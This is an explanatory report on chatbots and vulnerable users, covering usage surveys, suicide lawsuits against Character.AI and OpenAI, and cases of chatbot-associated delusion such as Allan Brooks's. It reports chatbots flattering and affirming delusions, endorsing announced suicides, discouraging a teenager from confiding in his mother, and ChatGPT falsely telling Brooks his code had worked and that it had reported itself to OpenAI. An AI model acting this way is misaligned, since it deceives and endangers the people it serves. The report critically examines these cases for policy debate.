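# Reported harms from chatbots to vulnerable people, and whether individual cases justify regulating early

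## What is being claimed about chatbots and vulnerable people?

Since 2023, families, journalists, clinicians and courts have described cases in which a chatbot appeared to encourage someone towards suicide, delusion, violence or a dangerous medical choice. Most of the people in these accounts were vulnerable users, meaning that their age, a mental illness, isolation, cognitive decline or an acute crisis put them at higher risk. Some accounts are based on long chat logs and others on a single interview, and the allegations differ considerably.

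### Chatbots and companions

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. The chatbots discussed here all run on large language models, which learn statistical patterns from a vast body of text and write a reply by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions, keep a certain tone and decline certain requests. The prediction involves chance, so the same message can get different replies, and the developer cannot know in advance what a given user will read. This also makes old conversations hard to investigate, because rerunning one may not produce the same words.

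A companion chatbot is one marketed for friendship, romance or emotional support, such as Replika or Character.AI, where users talk with fictional characters. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are marketed as tools for searching, writing and coding. Companion chatbots more often have an avatar, claim to be sentient or turn to sexual talk, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from the Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), which advises Virginia's legislature.

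People also use general-purpose chatbots as companions. JCOTS cites work by the UK's AI Security Institute in which only 5% of people who turned to AI for emotional support used a product sold for companionship, and a 2025 survey of British teenagers in which ChatGPT was the favourite "companion", at 78%. In a six-month study that JCOTS describes, participants often began with a practical task and drifted into something more intimate, and some ended up dependent on the chatbot or grieving over it. Companies have also made general-purpose products more like companions by training them to sound warm and keep a consistent character.

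This makes it hard to draft a law. Virginia's legislature considered two chatbot bills in 2026. The House bill covered systems that simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions and keeping up personal dialogue. The Senate bill covered nearly any program that accepts open-ended language and holds a conversation over several turns, if its operator had at least 500,000 monthly users. A narrow definition risks missing the products that most people confide in, but broadening it also brings in a lot of other uses, such as homework help.

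### How many people use them, and for what

OpenAI says ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item from December 2026 that cites Bloomberg. The company's figure in February was 900 million. Something that happens to one in a million of these users each week would happen about 1,200 times a week.

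The most detailed figures on what people do with chatbots come from the United States. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 for the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. About half used chatbots, and about a quarter did so daily. ChatGPT was used by 44% of adults, and Character.AI by 10% or fewer. Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, based on the same survey, reports that 20% of adults had used chatbots for medical advice, 10% for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. The last two groups probably overlap, so the 14% that JCOTS gives for them together is likely too high. Younger adults account for much of the emotional use. Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* puts the share at 20% among adults under 30, 13% among those aged 30 to 49, and 2% among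 those 65 and over.

McClain, Anderson and colleagues surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in the autumn of 2025 for *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026). Of these teenagers, 64% used chatbots, 16% had used them for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Only about half of parents said their teenager used chatbots.

Secrecy was more common in a survey by RAND, a policy research organisation, published as *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026). The researchers asked 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 whether they had used a chatbot for advice or help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. In November 2025, 19.2% said yes, up from 13.1% a year earlier. About the same share (19.8%) had received counselling from a mental health professional. Among those who had asked a chatbot, 63% had told nobody about it and 92% found the advice somewhat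 or very helpful, though the researchers caution that the high rating may reflect the chatbots' flattery more than the quality of their guidance.

All of these numbers depend heavily on the question asked. Open Minds' *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress* reports a December 2025 survey of 507 adults for George Mason University, in which 53.6% used chatbots for "stress, anxiety, or other mental health needs". That is more than five times Pew's figure for emotional support. Managing stress is much broader than seeking emotional support, and someone who asks for a breathing exercise or a revision timetable might count as doing the first but not the second. Even so, wording alone probably doesn't explain such a wide gap, and Pew's sample is ten times larger.

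At the other extreme, OpenAI's researchers reported in 2025 that 1.9% of ChatGPT conversations concerned relationships, feelings or personal reflection, a figure cited in The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched*. This share of conversations cannot be converted into a share of people, because someone who uses ChatGPT for work every day and confides in it once a month adds very little to the figure.

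The wider public is more negative than the young users in RAND's survey. Pew Research Center (2026) found in August that Americans are more likely to say chatbots hurt than help people who use them for loneliness, depression or stress.

### Four different accusations

Public debate tends to speak of chatbots "driving" people to harm. Behind that word are at least four separate claims, which these invented examples illustrate:

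- The chatbot failed to intervene. A man writes that he can see no reason to go on, and the chatbot carries on polishing the cover letter he had asked for.
- The chatbot supplied information. A woman asks how to come off her blood-pressure pills without seeing a doctor, and the chatbot writes her a schedule.
- The chatbot agreed with a harmful belief. A student writes that his neighbours are sending him messages through the radiator, and the chatbot replies that he is right to trust his instincts.
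- The chatbot steered the person. A teenager mentions a quarrel with her sister, and the chatbot tells her, unasked, that her family is holding her back and that she should stop answering their calls.

Steering here means introducing, endorsing or escalating a harmful course of action. In some cases it is hard to distinguish from agreement. If a chatbot agrees with a man that his food is poisoned, he may well stop eating even though the chatbot never told him to.

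Each accusation implies a different fault and a different remedy, though all four can apply to a conversation that lasts for months. Blaming a chatbot for failing to intervene assumes that its maker owes the user something that the maker of a notebook or a search engine does not. The usual remedy is a crisis protocol, a required procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thinking and directing the user to human help. If the complaint is that the chatbot provided information, the remedy is for it to refuse such requests, which will also frustrate a nurse or novelist who asks the same thing. Agreement with a delusion calls for changes in how developers train the model. Steering is the hardest to excuse because the user did not ask for it, but it is also the easiest to misread from an excerpt, because the reader has to see the earlier messages to know who first raised the idea.

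Different kinds of claim are easily confused, as an early survey of the problem shows. Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025) ("iatrogenic" means caused by medical treatment) is by Allen Frances, an emeritus professor of psychiatry at Duke University, and a student co-author. They searched academic databases, news media and technology journalism from November 2024 to July 2025, and they call the result "necessarily anecdotal". Their paragraph on suicide lists four items. Several chatbots urged suicide on a psychiatrist who was posing as a 14-year-old boy, which is steering, but in a test. Another chatbot answered a factual question from "someone" who had just expressed suicidal thoughts; Frances and the co-author do not make clear whether this was a patient or a researcher. A third told a college student to "please die". The last item is a mother's allegation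 in a lawsuit against Character.AI. Each deserves attention, but a reader who counts them as four instances of the same thing will misjudge what has been established.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user even when this makes its replies less accurate or harms the user's interests, comes up in almost every account of these cases. It arises largely from training. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies and mark the ones they prefer. The developer uses those choices to build a scoring system, then adjusts the chatbot to write replies that score well. People tend to like agreement, so agreement scores well even when the user is wrong. The conversation itself can make the problem worse, because the model predicts each reply from everything that came before. If fifty messages have treated a conspiracy as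 real, another that does the same becomes likely. For most users, the harm is limited to something like praise for a bad business plan, but when someone is losing touch with reality, the chatbot may keep agreeing with false beliefs that everyone else disputes.

Whether companies want this is disputed. An article in Psychiatric Times claims that maximising engagement has been the highest priority in all programming of language models, but cites only a guide to marketing analysis. The commercial motive is plausible, but that citation does not establish it. JCOTS says the training method optimises for engagement, which is imprecise, since the method directly rewards approval from human raters. JCOTS also accepts that such features can do harm without anyone intending it, and that a warm, affirming tone helps some people reflect on things they would not tell another person.

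### The records behind the reports

A report's credibility depends on the kind of record it is based on. The list below ranks these records roughly from weakest to strongest as evidence that a chatbot contributed to a particular person's harm.

The first record of a case is usually a press interview, in which a relative or former user tells a reporter what happened, often with a few screenshots. The interview can establish that the person existed, what the family saw and roughly when things changed, but not what the unseen messages contained. Reporters also understandably look for striking cases. JCOTS reports that *The New York Times* documented more than 50 cases of psychological crisis associated with chatbots within about a year, but this count does not show how many users never had such a crisis.

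A complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, is often far more detailed than a news story and may quote the chat log at length. But lawyers write it to win, and they choose the quotations. The company's reply is likewise one side's account. Readers also tend to make too much of an American judge's refusal to dismiss a case at the outset. At that stage the judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal wrong, so the ruling does not mean that anyone has proved them. If the parties settle, the court may never rule on the facts.

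A clinician's case report includes the observations of a trained person who examined the patient, which neither of these can reliably supply. It can record a diagnosis, earlier episodes, medication, drug use and lost sleep, any of which might explain a breakdown just as well as the chatbot does. It is often weak on the chat itself, which the clinician may know only from the patient's description. It also covers only one patient, with nobody to compare them to.

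The full transcript is the best evidence of what the chatbot wrote, better even than a court's summary. It shows who raised a subject first, how often the chatbot suggested getting help, and whether its tone changed over the weeks, so it is usually the only record that lets readers tell which of the four claims above fits a case. Excerpts can mislead, because a family and a company can each quote accurately from the same transcript and leave opposite impressions. Even the full transcript doesn't show what the person was thinking, what was happening at home, or what would have happened to the same person without the chatbot.

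A finding by a court or coroner comes last, often years later. In a civil trial, each side can challenge the other's evidence and call experts before a judge or jury decides whether the claim is more likely true than not. A coroner investigates how someone died, and in England and Wales is not allowed to decide who is legally liable. Such findings are the strongest record of an individual case, but a verdict that a chatbot contributed to one death does not show how many more deaths legislators should expect.

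### The question for lawmakers

American states introduced almost 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 states had passed one by the end of July, according to JCOTS. JCOTS finds little scientific support for a general causal link between chatbot design and emotional harm, but it still recommends legislation, arguing that some users have suffered extreme harm and that the companies hold most of the data needed to learn more. Frances and the co-author would go further and have chatbots pass something like the approval process for new medicines, in which the maker must show that benefits outweigh risks before the product reaches the public.

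However, a rule that responds to the worst cases applies to everyone, including the many young people who told RAND's researchers that a chatbot had helped and that nobody else knew. If the chatbot stopped answering, some of them might turn to a person and others to no one. Waiting for better evidence is also difficult because companies change their products constantly, so a careful study may describe a version that no longer exists. The question is whether lawmakers may act on reports of individual cases or must wait for studies that compare chatbot users with similar people who don't use them.

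## What happened in the reported suicides?

The best-documented reports are of suicides, most of which became public because a family sued. No court is known to have decided what part a chatbot played in any of the deaths described here.

### Chai and Character.AI

In March 2023 a Belgian man in his thirties died by suicide after six weeks of conversation with "Eliza", a character on the app Chai. According to his widow, who shared the chat logs with journalists, he had become extremely anxious about climate change and used the chatbot as an outlet. According to press reports, Eliza's replies encouraged his belief that AI would save the planet if he gave up his life. They included a question about why, if he wanted to die, he hadn't done it sooner, and a promise that the two of them would live together in paradise. Chai's founder acknowledged the death and said the company was working to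 make the model safer, partly by showing "helpful text" beneath conversations on dangerous subjects.

Eliza's question about why the man had not died sooner is hard to read as innocent. The evidence of the chatbot's effect on him is much weaker, because he was already in distress when he turned to the app and his widow is the main source for how he changed over those six weeks.

Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, died in November 2023 after talking extensively with several chatbots on Character.AI. She confided her suicidal thoughts mainly to one that played Hero, a character from the video game *Omori*. Other chatbots, including some that played characters from children's series such as Harry Potter, had sexually explicit conversations with her, which the chatbots often started. If this account is accurate, they steered a child towards sexual talk. The separate complaint about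 suicide is that she told a chatbot what she was thinking and no person came to help.

Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, died in Florida in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI that October, calling its product "dangerous and untested". She alleges that he formed an intense attachment to a chatbot that played Daenerys Targaryen, from *Game of Thrones*, and became increasingly isolated. In one of their last conversations, after he had expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot asked him to "come home to me as soon as possible, my love".

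That line is alarming because of what he had told the chatbot earlier. On its own it is ordinary romantic role-play, and it doesn't show whether the model's reply drew on those earlier messages. In May 2025 a judge let the case go ahead, saying she was "not prepared" at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. A trial might have revealed more of the conversation, but Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026.

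### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died on 11 April 2025 after about seven months of regular ChatGPT use. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, found the conversations on his phone, and in August they sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* (2025) quotes the chats at length.

According to the complaint, Adam began asking ChatGPT about geometry, chemistry and Spanish grammar in September 2024, and later about universities, driving rules and how to become a doctor. By late autumn, when his dog and his grandmother had recently died, he was asking why he felt lonely and anxious but not sad. ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and offered to talk more. When he wrote that the thought of suicide calmed him, it replied that many anxious people find comfort in imagining an "escape hatch". Towards the end of his life, he lost his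 place on the school basketball team and moved to online classes because of a chronic illness.

Some of the early exchanges look different without the commentary of the lawyers, who present all of this as a product drawing a boy in. When Adam called life meaningless, ChatGPT asked him what still mattered, and he answered that he lived for his family and wanted to see how their lives turned out. A school counsellor might well have asked the same question, but could also have phoned his parents.

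The later excerpts are much harder to defend. When Adam said that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it replied that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see", while it had seen everything and was still his friend. The Raines allege that after a suicide attempt in March 2025, ChatGPT told him to get medical attention but a few hours later discouraged him from telling his mother about his suicidal thoughts. Another time, he wrote that he wanted to leave evidence of his plan in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to and added, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you."

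The lawyers left some words out of the middle of that message, and they might soften it. Even if they do, Adam was describing a way for his family to find out, and ChatGPT offered the chat as a substitute.

Five days before he died, Adam told ChatGPT he did not want his parents to think they had done something wrong. It answered that this did not mean he owed them his survival, and offered to draft a suicide note. The Raines also allege that it gave him detailed information about suicide methods from January 2025, including on the night of his death.

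In their complaint, the Raines attribute these replies to decisions by OpenAI. They say ChatGPT refused outright to discuss self-harm when it came out in 2022. In May 2024, five days before releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI instructed it to stay in such conversations and give users room to feel heard, but not to encourage or enable self-harm. In February 2025 the company took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told the model to "take extra care in risky situations". According to the complaint, Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April.

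The dates support only part of this argument. The refusal rule ended months before Adam began using ChatGPT regularly. The February change might explain why things got worse, but it cannot explain why ChatGPT started discussing methods with him, because the complaint puts that in January. A flat refusal is also not obviously safer for someone who has told nobody else.

The Raines' accusation that OpenAI failed to intervene has firmer support. According to Arshad (2025), in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*, the company's software flagged 377 messages in Adam's chats for signs of self-harm. The family alleges that OpenAI did nothing about them. The family's lawyers also count about 200 mentions of suicide by Adam and more than 1,200 by ChatGPT. ChatGPT's higher count is limited evidence of harm, because a reply urging someone to ring a suicide helpline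 also counts as a mention.

### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. The company called the death a tragedy but said that a full reading of the chat history showed it "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

As part of its defence, OpenAI says Adam told ChatGPT that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. It also says that he looked for information about suicide elsewhere, including on at least one other AI platform, and that he was taking a medication that can make suicidal thoughts worse. If this is right, the complaint's description of him as "filled with optimism" in the autumn of 2024 is incomplete. But a long history of suicidal thoughts would also make him the kind of user for whom the replies quoted above are most dangerous.

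OpenAI also says that ChatGPT directed Adam to "crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times", as Claims Journal (2025) reported. Both this and the claim that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his parents can be true. The Raines accept that it sometimes offered crisis resources, and after they sued, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can work at first and then weaken over a long conversation.

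According to the complaint, Adam's chats came to 300 messages in a single day by April, but many had nothing to do with suicide, so the 377 flagged messages are a better comparison for the 100 referrals to help. If each referral answered a different flagged message, and the total was not far above 100, ChatGPT pointed him to help after a little over a quarter of them. The timing of the referrals also matters, because fifty in December would count for little if there were none in his last week, but neither side has published a breakdown by date.

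The two sides also disagree about whether Adam sought help from the people around him. According to OpenAI, he told ChatGPT in his last weeks that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted and that they had ignored him. The Raines say he never told them he was suicidal. He told ChatGPT that he had tried to get his mother to notice an injury from one of his attempts, so his family may not have recognised something he considered a cry for help.

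The most criticised part of OpenAI's answer is its claim that Adam misused the product. *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites 'misuse' of ChatGPT* (Lawler, 2025) reports that the terms of use forbid teenagers from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and forbid anyone from bypassing its protections or using it for suicide or self-harm. OpenAI says Adam got round warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions, such as "building a character". It also invokes Section 230, an American law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. Whether the law covers text written by a company's own model is contested.

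The claim about a fictional character matters to the facts, because if ChatGPT treated the requests as help with a story, it did not knowingly help with a suicide. But the claim can explain only some of the exchanges, since Adam also sent photographs of his injuries, and in their last conversation ChatGPT wrote that it knew what he was asking. The terms of use are relevant only to who is liable. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT as the company had designed it to work. OpenAI will also have difficulty calling such use unforeseeable, because it had written instructions for how ChatGPT should respond to suicidal users.

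Reading the transcripts could resolve much of this dispute. OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint had quoted "selective portions" of them and that it had filed the transcripts under seal to protect sensitive material. In a December update, the company added that the family wanted only part of them to stay sealed and that it would follow the court's decision.

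### Zane Shamblin and Joshua Enneking

In November 2025, plaintiffs filed seven more lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT drove people to suicide or delusion, including some with no earlier mental health problems (Fortune, 2025). Two of the suits concern Zane Shamblin and Joshua Enneking.

Shamblin was 23 and had recently finished a master's degree at Texas A&M University when he died in July 2025. Around 4 a.m. on his last morning, he indicated to ChatGPT that it was time to end his life. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from a University of Minnesota law journal, quotes part of its reply: "rest easy. king, you did good". In another message from his last hours, ChatGPT told him that he was not rushing but "just ready".

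These messages are unambiguous, unlike the line in Setzer's case. Shamblin had announced his suicide, and ChatGPT approved of it. The messages don't show how he reached that point, including whether he or ChatGPT first raised the idea in the preceding weeks or months. His parents claim that ChatGPT not only encouraged him at the end but also caused a delusional disorder and his suicidal thoughts, which is a much larger claim. They also accuse OpenAI of violating California's laws on manslaughter and aiding a suicide, which they can do in a civil suit even if no prosecutor has charged anyone.

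Enneking, who died in August 2025, had earlier difficulties and had told ChatGPT about his anxiety, his struggles with gender identity and his suicidal thoughts. His mother, Karen Enneking, alleges that ChatGPT gave him information relevant to a suicide method. The most distinctive claim in her suit is that ChatGPT told him only "imminent plans with specifics" would lead to a report to the authorities, and that nobody was alerted when he later described the steps he was taking. If this is right, either OpenAI had a procedure for such reports and it failed, or it had none and ChatGPT described a nonexistent safeguard to a man who may have been relying on it.

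Details in these filings need checking. In a memorandum asking a court to handle eight cases together, the plaintiffs' lawyers gave Enneking's age as 32 on one page and 26 on another (press accounts give 26). They also attributed "AI-related delusional disorder" to ChatGPT in all eight cases, including Raine's, although his parents' complaint opens with an account of despair and isolation and mentions no delusion. The law professor Eugene Volokh posted the memorandum in *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) and described it as partisan but potentially helpful.

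OpenAI has responded to these cases mostly in general terms. Its *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) asked the public to reserve judgment because first filings often leave out relevant circumstances. OpenAI's answer in Raine partly supports that request because it added a medical history and more than 100 referrals to a story the public had heard from one side. Similar material may not exist for Shamblin or Enneking.

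### The cases filed in 2026

More families have sued since. In January 2026 a mother sued over the death of her 40-year-old son, calling ChatGPT "inherently dangerous". He had long, emotional conversations with it before his death, and police found his body in November 2025. In June a Canadian mother sued in California over the suicide of her 24-year-old daughter, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged her daughter's suicidal thoughts (Law360, *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*).

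The youngest person in the 2026 suits is Mathias Habib, a Lebanese 15-year-old who died on 22 April 2026. His parents allege that ChatGPT contributed to his death through conversations about nihilism, existentialism, death and suicide. Tech Justice Law (2026), a litigation group that has brought many of the cases against OpenAI, announced the suit in October. Plenty of teenagers discuss nihilism without coming to harm, so the case will depend on whether ChatGPT kept treating his questions as philosophy after they had become personal. The eight earlier cases all concern GPT-4o. Mathias died a year after Adam Raine, when OpenAI had already introduced parental controls, so if his parents are right, the problem continued after the company's first round of fixes.

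Most of the ChatGPT suits in California now share one proceeding. Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated twelve of them, including Raine, Shamblin and Enneking, in San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re: Petition for Coordination* (3 February 2026). OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it. The order also paused all twelve until a new judge took over.

That judge, Ethan Schulman, was still organising the plaintiffs' side in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). He appointed four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee, and warned them to work together without undue delay. The Raines had sued almost a year earlier. Bernard and Hendrix reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that Tech Justice Law expects its October cases, including Habib, to join the same proceeding.

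### Sorting the cases

The table sorts the named cases by what the chatbot did about suicide, according to the families or press reports. It leaves out deaths where the accounts centre on a delusion, such as that of Jonathan Gavalas, who used Google's Gemini.

| Person | Main accusation | What the public has seen of the chats |
|---|---|---|
| Belgian man, thirties | Agreed with a delusion; steered | Passages in the press, from logs his widow shared |
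| Juliana Peralta, 13 | Failed to intervene | Excerpts and descriptions from the family's side |
| Sewell Setzer, 14 | Failed to intervene; steered, if "come home" meant dying | Excerpts his mother's lawyers chose |
| Adam Raine, 16 | All four | Long excerpts from the family, short ones from OpenAI |
| Zane Shamblin, 23 | Steered, by endorsing a suicide he had announced | Excerpts from the family's side |
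| Joshua Enneking, 26 | Supplied information; failed to intervene | Excerpts from the family's side |
| Mathias Habib, 15 | Unclear so far; probably agreed with a harmful belief | The parents' allegations |

No complete transcript appears to be public for any of these people. Raine is the only case in which both sides have quoted the chats in detail, and OpenAI's additions changed the account considerably. The accounts in the other rows may change as much if the companies publish their side.

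Steering gets the most attention, and the evidence for it is strongest in the Raine and Shamblin excerpts and the passages from the Belgian man's logs. In Peralta's and Enneking's cases, the central complaint is that someone disclosed suicidal thoughts and the software had no effective way to bring in another person. A crisis protocol could address that directly, but it would do less about a chatbot that tells a boy his brother does not really know him, because such a message need not mention suicide.

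The clearest example of a failure to intervene is the death of a 29-year-old American woman in February 2025. Five months later, her parents discovered that she had spent months discussing her mental health with a ChatGPT "therapist" called Harry. Its replies included advice to seek more help, but it had no means of alerting anyone else.

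## What happened in the cases of delusion, violence and dangerous advice?

Other reports describe people who lost touch with reality, followed dangerous medical or drug advice, or used a chatbot while planning an attack. Some of them also died by suicide, but the accounts focus on the events before their deaths.

The largest group of cases involves AI-associated delusion, a fixed false belief that arises or worsens during chatbot use. The press often calls this "AI psychosis", but psychosis is a broader condition that can include hallucinations and disorganised speech, and some of the people described below were never diagnosed with it.

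### Allan Brooks

Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter from near Toronto, had no history of mental illness. In May 2025 he spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking with ChatGPT, and came to believe he had discovered a kind of mathematics that could take down the internet. He recovered and gave *The New York Times* his entire chat history, more than 3,000 pages with 90,000 words from him and over a million from ChatGPT. The newspaper's investigation, reprinted by DT Next as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, makes his case the easiest to follow from start to finish.

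Brooks had used ChatGPT for a couple of years. He asked it for recipes, complained to it about his divorce and once checked whether shepherd's pie would kill his dog. Its answers had always seemed right to him.

On 6 May, after watching a video about pi with his eight-year-old son, Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain the number. The conversation drifted into physics, and he remarked that mathematics seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world. ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, saw this as the point where the chatbot went from fairly accurate to flattering. In *Man vs. Machine*, a profile for *Toronto Life*, Milton (2026) counts only 36 messages between the first question about pi and ChatGPT's announcement that Brooks had "pierced the veil".

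Around midnight Brooks asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT told him he sounded "not even remotely crazy". When he objected that he hadn't finished high school, it replied that Leonardo da Vinci had no formal education either.

Over the next few days, Brooks turned the idea into a project. He named the chatbot Lawrence, after the butler he had always joked about hiring if he got rich. ChatGPT called the theory "chronoarithmics" and told him it was worth patenting. When Brooks asked what else it might apply to, ChatGPT suggested cryptography. It wrote real programs to test this, and when they made little progress, it falsely told him that they had worked. It then told Brooks that he had shown the world's digital security could be broken and that he had to warn people.

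On 15 May Brooks contacted the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and cryptographers with messages ChatGPT had drafted. Almost nobody replied. ChatGPT said the silence showed how serious his findings were, and when he wondered whether he had attracted unwelcome attention, it told him that surveillance by a national security agency was "now probable". He started peering through his curtains before going out, and looked for agents when he dropped his son at school.

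By this point he was spending more than ten hours a day on ChatGPT, sleeping badly, skipping meals and smoking more cannabis than usual. He wrote that he had lost his mind and needed human help, and ChatGPT responded with compliments. When he said his brother thought he was manic, it listed reasons why he was not having delusions of grandeur and told him he didn't need his brother to believe him.

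Brooks broke free of the delusion on 24 May by describing the theory to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was real at "approaching 0%". According to Milton, he had tried Gemini once before, and it had replied that he would be a modern Einstein if the theory held up. The second time, he asked in more neutral terms. He then passed messages between the two chatbots until ChatGPT replied that it had made everything up.

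The newspaper's reporters gave Gemini and Anthropic's Claude excerpts of fewer than 20 messages from the original conversation and had them write the next reply. Both encouraged Brooks much as ChatGPT had, so his experience does not show that Gemini was the safer product. The test was small, but it supports the reporters' explanation that Gemini helped because Brooks presented the whole story to it at once, in a new conversation.

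Brooks then demanded that ChatGPT report itself to OpenAI, and it repeatedly told him that it had done so and that people would review the conversation. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later studied the full chats. *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) recounts that Adler knew ChatGPT could not report itself but found its claims so convincing that he asked OpenAI to check. The company confirmed that they were false. Brooks also wrote to customer support and at first got generic answers, but one employee eventually acknowledged "a critical failure in the safeguards".

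Brooks supplied the original idea and plenty of the enthusiasm, so ChatGPT did not steer everything in the transcript. But it introduced the cryptography, the emergency and the duty to warn the authorities, and it argued against Brooks's brother, who had told him to snap out of it. Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and it is hard to see what else a layman could have asked.

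It is less clear whether Brooks was ill. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chats, saw "signs of a manic episode with psychotic features" and thought his cannabis use was significant because it can cause psychosis. Brooks disagrees, because he had smoked for decades without trouble. The therapist he began seeing in July did not think he had been psychotic or clinically delusional. A delusion is supposed to be a fixed belief, and Brooks kept doubting his. His best friend, who mostly saw screenshots, also got caught up in the story, which suggests that someone could find it persuasive without being ill.

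OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the product responds to people in distress. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent support for progress of this kind. In its simulations, built from 40 reported cases, two recent commercial models rarely confirmed a delusion, although smaller open models often did. Brooks sued in November 2025. OpenAI called his experience "an incredibly heartbreaking situation" but had not filed a defence when Milton wrote in March 2026.

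Brooks now works for the Human Line, a support group with more than 200 people. Some members' stories resemble his. Joe Alary, another Ontario man, spent more than $25,000 on computing equipment for a physics theory. He also refused mood stabilisers his doctors had prescribed, after his chatbot agreed with his doubts about them. Tom Millar, who had post-traumatic stress disorder before he used ChatGPT, spent time in a psychiatric ward and applied to be pope. The members' accounts are useful for learning what such episodes have in common, but everyone in the group joined because something had gone wrong for them or a relative.

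### A case from a psychiatric hospital

If doctors were treating Brooks at the time, they have published nothing about his case. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a case with both a clinical history and chat logs, which the psychiatrists reviewed. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* calls it probably the first clinically described case in a peer-reviewed journal.

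The patient, "Ms A", was a 26-year-old medical professional who understood how language models work. She had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, for which she took an antidepressant and a prescription stimulant. She had never been psychotic or manic. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier.

After a "36-hour sleep deficit" while on call, she began using GPT-4o for everyday questions and to find out whether her brother had left behind an AI version of himself. She stayed up a second night with it, giving it details about him and telling it to use "magical realism energy". ChatGPT warned her that it could not replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it listed traces of him online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As she became more convinced, it wrote: "You're not crazy. You're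 not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

A few hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother. The doctors withheld the stimulant, tapered the antidepressant and tried several antipsychotics. Her delusions resolved, and she went home after seven days with a diagnosis of "unspecified psychosis".

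Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted both earlier medicines, and she went back to ChatGPT. Three months later, after losing sleep on a flight, she again believed she was in touch with her brother. She spent another three days in hospital. By then OpenAI had moved her to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate".

This relapse is the most informative part of the report. Pierre and colleagues say the second set of delusions arose largely without encouragement from ChatGPT, and they accept that this supports the view that the chatbot's role was coincidental. She had lost sleep and taken a stimulant before both episodes. A sceptic could reasonably say that these made her ill and that ChatGPT merely supplied the subject of her delusions, as radio or television did for earlier generations.

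The psychiatrists nevertheless conclude from the logs that ChatGPT helped her first delusions form. Unlike a radio, ChatGPT could reply to her, and it took up her idea, added to it and told her she wasn't crazy. Both views could be right if she was already close to psychosis that night and the replies pushed her further. Live Science also quoted an outside expert, the Columbia neuropsychiatrist Amandeep Jutla, who thought the chatbot was unlikely to be the only cause. One case is not enough to determine how much ChatGPT contributed, because nobody knows what would have happened to her after the same two sleepless nights without it.

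A second published case has a similar complication. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. Shah and Morrin attribute the episode to a substance. As far as they could tell, the chatbot reinforced his delusions and contradicted the medical advice he was getting. That matters even if chatbots never cause psychosis by themselves, because a patient who believes one may refuse treatment.

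### Delusions that ended in death

Joe Ceccanti, a 48-year-old American, went into hospital with a psychotic episode that the lawyers in his case blame on ChatGPT. He later resumed using it and stopped therapy, and he died by suicide in August 2025. His case is one of the seven lawsuits filed that November, and OpenAI has responded to them mostly in general terms. The sequence of events alone can't show whether returning to ChatGPT or stopping therapy mattered more. Knowing whether ChatGPT encouraged him to stop therapy would help.

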